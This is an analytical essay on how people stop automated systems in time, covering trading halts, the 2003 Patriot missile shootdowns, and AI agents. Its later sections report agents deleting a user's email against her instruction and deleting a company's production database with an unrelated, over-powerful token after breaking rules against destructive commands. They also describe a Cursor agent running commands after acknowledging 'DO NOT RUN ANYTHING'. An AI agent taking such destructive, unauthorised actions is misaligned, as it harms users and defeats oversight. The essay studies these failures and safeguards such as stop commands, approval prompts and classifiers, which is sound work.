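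If sellers are offering the share at $23.75 and nobody will buy, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all of those offers or the sellers cancel them, normal trading continues. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five. Traders can use the time to look for news, check their data and call clients. Trading then restarts with an auction, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, so the first new price comes from many orders at once.

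Price bands would have been a poor defence against Knight's error. A price that rises 10 percent over 45 minutes rises only about 1 percent every five minutes, and the band moves up with it. Pre-trade limits would have worked much better, but they can't stop a panic in which every firm's orders are legitimate.

### Do pauses calm markets?

Supporters argue that a pause gives people time to think and brings buyers back. The main objection is that traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it starts, because they fear they will be unable to sell once the price reaches the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) calls this the magnet effect, since the limit seems to attract the price.

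The same paper argues that price limits in China had a cooling effect, but calls earlier findings controversial. Some researchers found that volatility spilled over into later trading, while others found no such spillover when prices hit the lower limit. Under the American rules, a share normally trades again after five or ten minutes, so traders have less reason to fear a pause than they do under the Chinese limits, which can leave them unable to sell for the rest of the day.

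*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used simulated traders instead of market data. Price limits and trading halts with the same price range and duration were about equally good at preventing a fall. The simulation tested mistaken orders in a single stock, which is close to Knight's case but not to a general panic. The paper also cites work in which traders hurried to sell as an index approached the level that would trigger a halt, so the circuit breaker itself sometimes caused a sharp fall.

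The crash of 1987 gives some reason to doubt that circuit breakers limit losses. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers and also some of the largest losses. But those countries differed from others in many ways, and a halt can't restore the value of shares that investors have good reason to sell. A halt is more likely to help when the price has fallen because of an error or a brief shortage of buyers.

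The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in American shares that year, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Only 11 percent of limit states led to a pause, so most ended within 15 seconds. This is encouraging, but the figures don't show whether traders had rushed towards the band, so they don't settle the question of the magnet effect. The committee saw no need to change the bands.

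The bands apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. By May, US exchanges had scheduled overnight trading to begin in December 2026, and the committee was preparing a proposal for bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. Automatic protection probably matters more during those hours, when fewer people are at their desks.

### Warnings about AI traders

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that autonomous AI trading agents could make markets more volatile if they all reacted the same way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that she thought new regulation might be necessary. The Bank was exploring kill switches to contain such volatility, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial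 Policy Committee said such agents might also collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

These are warnings about what could happen. Human traders interviewed that month in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

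If many firms used similar AI traders and triggered their kill switches at the same moment, buyers could vanish while the market was still open, as they did in the crash of 2010. Regulators would probably need to pause trading in the affected shares at the same time.

### When is a pause safe?

A pause gives people time to think only if the situation doesn't get much worse in the meantime. Trading meets this condition fairly well because an exchange can hold every order where it is and can cancel some trades afterwards. Some software similarly delays a deletion so that the user can reverse it.

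Even in a market, waiting has drawbacks. Shareholders can't sell during a halt, however bad the news. A firm that has bought futures and plans to sell the matching shares may be unable to make the second trade. These problems are usually tolerable for five minutes, but they grow with the length of the pause and are worse if related markets stay open.

An aircraft has no equivalent of a trading halt. After its autopilot disconnected, Air France 447 hit the sea in less time than a standard pause in trading in a single share lasts.

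## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: seconds to veto a launch

Neither waiting nor shooting is a safe fallback for a missile crew. The crew can pause by holding its fire, but if the object on the radar is an incoming missile, the people the battery is there to protect may die.

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between the two incidents, commanders added a step meant to stop batteries from firing automatically.

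### From radar track to launch

A battery's radar detects an object and follows it as a track. Software classifies the track from the object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether the object sends a coded reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF system replies. The crew can then compare the classification with information from other sources.

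*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if the crew authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of its crews after the two incidents.

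Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded skies, where the software is more likely to misclassify a track, so the Army originally advised against using automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot had to intercept ballistic missiles that flew too fast for a crew to direct each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. In 1992, he wrote a paper on the risks of automating air defence, but the Army kept using automatic mode.

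### The Tornado: about one minute to decide

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait just before 3 a.m. local time. As it began to descend, its path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says the symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated such a missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The summary says the crew then launched a Patriot missile, so the launch was not simply automatic.

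The crew had about one minute to decide. That is more than 20 times the average takeover time in driving simulators, but they had little to check the symbol against. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't show. The airmen could follow the procedure for flying without IFF only if they knew about the fault. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery didn't have those codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

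The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or recognising false alarms. The software's criteria were also broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

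### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period.

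Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. But they made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units counted in Hawley's earlier Armed Forces Journal article, *Not by widgets alone* (2011). The Tornado was the only one of the 11 targets classified as an anti-radiation missile. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements. The Board similarly noted that batteries worked largely automatically and crews learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

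### The F/A-18: a second look that failed

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units began putting their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each launch. On paper, people now had to enable a launch rather than just have the chance to veto it.

Ten days after the first incident, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises Central Command's findings, one battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made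 everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

There was no ballistic missile. Central Command's summary doesn't explain the false track, but Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. On its final approach, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Accounts of the last order differ. According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the tactical director there said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the tactical director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Neither account gives the number of seconds available.

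### Why the extra decision was not enough

On both accounts, a person made a decision that led to the launch. If the command centre ordered the launch, its staff chose deliberately, but their evidence looked stronger than it was because the two batteries could both be wrong for the same reason.

If the tactical director meant only to prepare, the problem was what the order did. Returning a launcher to "ready" both prepared it and removed the last barrier to firing:

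| Arrangement | What releases the missile | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Crew authorises the engagement | No launch |
| Automatic mode, launchers ready | Software | Launch |
| Automatic mode, launchers on standby | Someone returns a launcher to "ready" | No launch |
| Weapon Safe, added later | Crew consents to engaging that track | No launch |

After the war, the Army added a feature called Weapon Safe. It requires the operator's consent for a particular track, so getting a launcher ready should no longer fire a missile by accident. That addresses the problem in Hawley's account, but not the one in the Post's, where the operators were already confident that they were seeing a missile and would probably have consented.

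The tactical director could also still abort the missile after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not doing so, saying there was enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. To abort the missile, the tactical director would have had to start doubting a threat that two batteries had just confirmed, and do so before the missile hit.

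The standby rule didn't prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, but it may have stopped other mistaken launches in those ten days. There is no public count of false tracks that appeared and vanished while launchers were on standby. Still, the shootdown is good evidence that adding a human decision does little if the person has the same bad information as the software or doesn't know what their order will do.

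### Training crews to doubt the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance, because attention declines on a long watch. He also argues that if the crew is poorly trained, an automated system is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

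Hawley's main remedy is expertise. Before the war, training emphasised rote drills and certifying crews for duty. He wanted crews to practise on difficult and ambiguous cases until they knew when to trust a classification and when to question it. He estimated that reaching even a basic professional level takes several years of full-time work, but the Army tended to move people to other jobs before then.

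The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to query the system about a classification. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before. In tests of software upgrades, crews still made similar mistakes when events did not go as expected.

Hawley has a good claim to have foreseen the problem. After the war, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. The evidence for his remedy is weaker. He says people are very poor at supervising automation, but he also wants to give them more control over it, which works only if expertise makes up for much of that weakness. His team tried its training method with members of an operational unit and reported positive results, but neither of his articles gives figures or compares how expert and ordinary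 crews handle an unexpected false track.

Hawley also blames the way the military buys systems. Most serious testing comes just before a system enters service, when there is little time or money to redesign it around its operators. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flaws in software development and procurement contribute to military accidents.

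### When missiles arrive faster than people can decide

Requiring consent for every launch can make missile defence impossible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew needs 10 seconds to check each track. The crew has time to check one missile that will arrive in a minute, but if 20 will arrive in that minute, it can check only six. Hawley accepts that defending against such attacks requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the automation too little can also cause a defence to fail.

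After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says that waiting for authorisation is often too slow against ballistic missiles, and that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot units had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the rule was never tested.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that human operators won't be able to process the data or keep up with the pace of decisions in future wars. It also argues that caution has a downside, because Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. These are reasons to automate, but they don't show that faster software will classify radar tracks correctly.

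One compromise would be to allow automatic fire at missiles but require the crew's consent to fire at aircraft. This would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the software had classified both as missiles. Choosing the mode by the number of simultaneous threats seems more promising. The crew would have to approve a shot at one doubtful track but could let the software handle a mass attack, although somebody would still have to recognise the attack in time to switch modes.

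Other measures reduce the number of bad decisions that reach the crew. The British inquiry called for narrower criteria for classifying missiles, and the officer who reviewed it recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after each take-off. The Defense Science Board recommended reliable IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of radar data and more operator control. Most of these measures would help even if the crew had only seconds to decide.

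### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. Under the January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. An "operator-supervised" system is autonomous but lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the operator-supervised category, and its semi-automatic mode the semi-autonomous one.

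The directive requires the controls of all these weapons to:

- be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by clearly indicating which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform;
- give transparent feedback on the system's status;
- provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

By Hawley's account, the first two might have prevented the F/A-18 launch if the tactical director's display had shown that the battery would fire as soon as a launcher was ready.

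The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each launch, and it sets no minimum time for a veto. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition. Patriot was already subject to a similarly vague requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says officials considered that requirement met by little more than having someone at the controls.

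Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they target objects rather than people. This exemption covers much of what Patriot does. Exempt systems skip the senior review but must still meet the requirements for testing, training and controls.

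It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised the directive since 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece published that week, described the update as still to come. A search in early December found no reissued text, although one may exist.

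A US Senate panel has approved a bill that would put more specific requirements into law. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene in or end an engagement, include fail-safes for manual control, and give operators adequate monitoring data.

According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. The 2003 standby rule was this kind of restriction, since automatic mode stayed on while the rule was in force.

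## AI agents that do damage before the user can stop them

An AI agent can delete a company's database in less time than a Patriot crew had to question what its radar showed. The damage is usually less serious than that of a missile launch, and people can often undo it if someone has prepared for that.

In February 2026, an agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who spent several minutes trying to stop it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model run commands on a computer and take instructions through chat apps. In April, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database (the live one that customers use) of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had no chance to intervene.

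### Four messages from a phone

Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she explained that this had worked well on a "toy" inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction to wait.

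Yue could see that something was wrong because the agent's commands appeared in the chat on her phone. One included a comment about a "nuclear option" that would trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. She sent four messages in about three minutes.

OpenClaw did have a stop command. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change that followed within days, shows how the command had worked until then. The software aborted a task only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) describe a longer list, which would have caught three of them:

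| Time | Yue's message | Stops the agent under the old list | Stops it under the new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | Asks what the agent is doing | No | No |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

Many reports said that the agent ignored Yue, but it may never have received her messages. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from January, says that by default any other message sent during a task waited in a queue until the task ended. Yue's settings are not public, so this is only the most likely explanation.

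Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed all its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Sending the word "stop" from her phone would probably have worked, as a reply on X quoted by PC Gamer (2026) pointed out, but she would have had to know that and remember it while her email was disappearing. She called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after weeks of success with the toy inbox.

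Windows Central reported a loss of hundreds of emails. The loss may not have been permanent, because the agent's comment referred to trashing the emails and the commands were for Gmail. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, deleted messages stay in Gmail's Trash for 30 days, where users can restore them. It is unclear whether Yue restored hers.

Almost everything known about the incident comes from Yue's posts and screenshots. OpenClaw's old code supports her account of the failed stop messages. Her explanation of why the agent started deleting is less certain. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but said she might have missed one.

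### One command in nine seconds

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database on Friday 24 April. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

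To do this, the agent searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway deleted the volume's backups along with it. Crane says this took nine seconds but doesn't say when he started counting.

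Crane doesn't mention seeing any request for approval, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Once Railway had accepted the command, stopping the agent would have made no difference. In Yue's case, by contrast, there was a working way to stop the agent, but she didn't know how to use it.

Railway confirmed the main technical facts in Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through its API, the interface for software, took effect immediately. The delay therefore didn't cover agents using the API, even though they act faster than people and don't hesitate.

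Railway already knew about the difference. On 13 April, another customer had lost a volume through the API. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect their cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab says Railway eventually recovered everything, and Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS got its data back. Earlier reports of a permanent loss, such as *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026), are out of date. Railway keeps off-site backups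 of all customers' data for disasters. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made backups look unavailable on the website, but Crane could not have known that.

Within days, Railway added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and delayed the deletion of backups too. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) cites the incident as the reason for the new delay. Cursor does not appear to have published a response.

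Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation and can produce a plausible one whatever the real cause was. Nothing else supports the claim that the agent guessed. The nine seconds, the staging task and the rules rest on Crane's account.

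If both owners are right, Yue's agent lost its instruction, while Crane's still had its rules and broke them. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and Yue's agent wrote her rule into it after the incident. That may keep an agent from losing a rule, but it doesn't keep an agent from breaking a rule it still has.

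### How much a fast reaction saves

In September 2026, a developer claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the claim, which rests only on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If the numbers are right, the average rate was

48,218 / 103 = 468 files a second.

A user who took three seconds to react would lose about 1,400 files. Three seconds is close to the average takeover time in driving simulators, where a tone tells the driver when to act. A user who had to notice the deletion unaided and stopped it after 30 seconds would lose about 14,000 files but save the remaining 71 percent.

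A faster reaction would not have helped PocketOS, because a single command deleted everything. Yue reacted quickly enough to save at least some of her email, but nothing she did had any effect until she reached the computer.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

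Experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones.

According to Anthropic, experienced users interrupt more because they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, while new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt. This is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which all users interrupt more. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions users missed.

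Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for each kind of stop were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or correct it | 32% |
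| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Most of these interruptions look like ordinary collaboration rather than emergency stops. Twelve percent of the pauses were for missing credentials. The PocketOS agent also had a credentials problem, but it searched for a token instead of asking.

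In a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic judged 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the rate applied evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). This is not the chance of an accident, because most irreversible actions are harmless and intended.

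The study has important limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. It covers one company's models, and the Claude Code data come overwhelmingly from software work. Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Anthropic also examined the actions one at a time and could see little of the systems around them, which can make it hard to judge whether an action is irreversible. Until late April, for example, deleting a Railway volume was reversible on the website but not through the API, and a reviewer who saw only the command might not have known this.

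### Too long to watch, too short to leave

A 45-second turn is long enough for a supervisor to lose focus but too short for them to leave. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, cite a long-standing guideline that people's attention drifts after about ten seconds of waiting. They interviewed 12 people who used agents daily and whose waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes. The users could not predict how long a wait would be. One said the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

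Ten of the 12 users often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and this sometimes worked. One noticed that the agent was looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But users mostly found the running log of the agent's reasoning and actions hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. When they returned, they had lost track of what the agent was doing.

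Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one that follows the agent's work and points out decisions the agent has made without asking. In a test with 16 people, Sidecar users switched away less and noticed gaps in their instructions, but reported a higher mental workload. The participants were making web apps and videos, so the test doesn't show whether Sidecar would help anyone catch a destructive command in time.

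Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. People stepped in to correct errors, add preferences they had not mentioned, and help with awkward parts of websites. Some also stopped the agent to prevent mistakes they couldn't reverse, particularly if it had failed at the task before. They had time to do this because the agent took about 13 seconds per step on the standard tasks.

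The participants fell into four groups. Some intervened often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, some took over late and finished the task themselves, and some hardly intervened at all. A product that relies on its user to catch errors will work very differently for someone who hardly intervenes.

### A stop control outside the message queue

Yue's objections went through the same channel as ordinary requests. A stop control should bypass that channel so that it works even if the model is busy, has lost its instructions or misunderstands the message. Crane mentions a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

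GoClaw's *Panic Stop* describes a more direct method in another agent product. The software checks each incoming message for a stop word before doing anything else with it. If it finds one, it cancels all the user's active sessions and interrupts any running commands. Repeating the word, as a panicking user might, also works.

OpenClaw has also changed its queue. According to its *Command queue*, new messages now reach the model during a task by default, but any command already running finishes first, and the model still decides how to respond. To abort the task outright, the user must send a recognised stop phrase and nothing else. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists 20 such phrases in English. The list doesn't include "stop deleting my email" or "wait", although "wait" worked in February.

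Exact matching prevents accidental stops, for instance when a user asks the agent to stop including weather reports in a daily summary. But an unnecessary stop usually delays the work by only a minute or two, while a missed one can let the agent delete an entire inbox. By the reasoning used to set alarm thresholds, the software should accept much looser wording, at least while the agent is deleting things. A stop button would avoid the wording problem. OpenClaw's browser interface already had one in February, but Yue was using a chat app.

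A stop command must also end everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's "/stop" command ends the current task, clears queued follow-ups, stops any helper agents and reports how many it stopped. Background processes can keep running, and the documentation tells users to ask the agent to kill them, which is a poor arrangement if the agent itself is misbehaving. As a last resort, a user can revoke the agent's access at the email provider or hosting company, much as a stock exchange can block a broker whose own kill switch has failed.

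### Undo and delayed deletion

If damage can be reversed for days, the user doesn't need to react within seconds. Railway's delay gives a customer 48 hours to respond, instead of the nine seconds that Crane reported. Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes of the deletion, so with the delay he would have had almost all 48 hours left. Abdelwahab advises making "the destructive thing slow" and recovery fast.

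Delayed deletion protects the user only if the agent can't cancel the delay or empty the trash itself, somebody notices the deletion before the time runs out, and the undo function works under pressure. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer describes accidentally deleting a development database and failing to recover it within the window. The customer reattached the volume but couldn't read it, and it remained scheduled for deletion. This is a single report, and the customer may have used the wrong command, but it is a good reason to practise a recovery before one is needed.

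Undoing an action also doesn't reverse the harm done in the meantime. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers still had to serve people on Saturday without their bookings. Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing a password, can't be undone, so the software has to delay them, for example by holding an email for a minute before sending it.

### Narrow credentials

Yue wanted suggestions, so her agent needed permission to read her email but not to delete it. With read-only access, it could not have deleted her email even after losing her instruction.

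In the PocketOS case, Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, while Abdelwahab says that they could be, but that Railway's website didn't make the choice clear. They are partly talking about different kinds of restriction. Most of those Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, such as in one project or environment, while Crane also wanted to limit what it could do. A token restricted to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database, but one restricted to managing domains could not.

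The agent also found a token that nobody had meant it to use. Giving it a separate token with fewer permissions would not have helped while it could still read a file containing a more powerful one. Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a service that keeps no tokens on the user's disk, issues short-lived credentials and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong.

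### Pauses that the agent starts itself

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and recommends that other developers do the same. Asking lets an agent stop before it takes a harmful action, but only if it recognises that it is unsure. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed when it should have asked, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

Another approach is to predict when the user would want to step in. Guo and colleagues trained models on their recordings to do this, and the predictions were 61 to 63 percent more accurate than those of the untrained versions. Users rated an agent that used the predictions as 37 percent more useful. However, the researchers left out users who hardly ever intervened, who are the people who most need an agent that stops by itself. The models also learned from what users noticed, so a danger that users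 tend to overlook, such as an overly powerful token in an unrelated file, would leave little trace in the recordings.

Software outside the model can force a pause before certain commands, whether or not the agent would pause on its own. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a code sent by text message. A forced pause would have given Crane a chance to stop the deletion, but only if he had read the request before approving it, and users often don't.

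## Approval prompts for AI agents and the people who answer them

An approval prompt is a small handover in which the agent stops until the user, who is often busy with other work, judges one action. There is usually no deadline for answering, but a developer may get dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer complains that having to approve something every ten seconds cancels out the time the agent is supposed to save.

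### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people answer these prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

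Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces most approval prompts with automatic review. A classifier, which is itself an AI model, decides whether each risky-looking action may run. Anthropic gives the totals below and the numbers that only one side caught, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
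| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

If either objection were enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught

937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6 percent.

Together, a human reviewer and the classifier therefore catch a share 76 percentage points higher than the human alone and 0.6 points higher than the classifier alone.

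The testers also refused only 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. A second check adds less when both checks fail on the same cases, as when identical sensors clog with the same sludge.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue during the session may have caused this decline, but it can explain only a small part of why testers approved most of the dangerous commands. If the early rate had lasted throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved the other 874. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", or not understood the commands. Each tester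 also got only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and the decline may instead reflect fast clickers being more likely to reach 50 prompts.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone whose customers depend on the database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The gap of 75 percentage points is so large that it would probably persist in a more realistic test, though the exact figures could change a lot.

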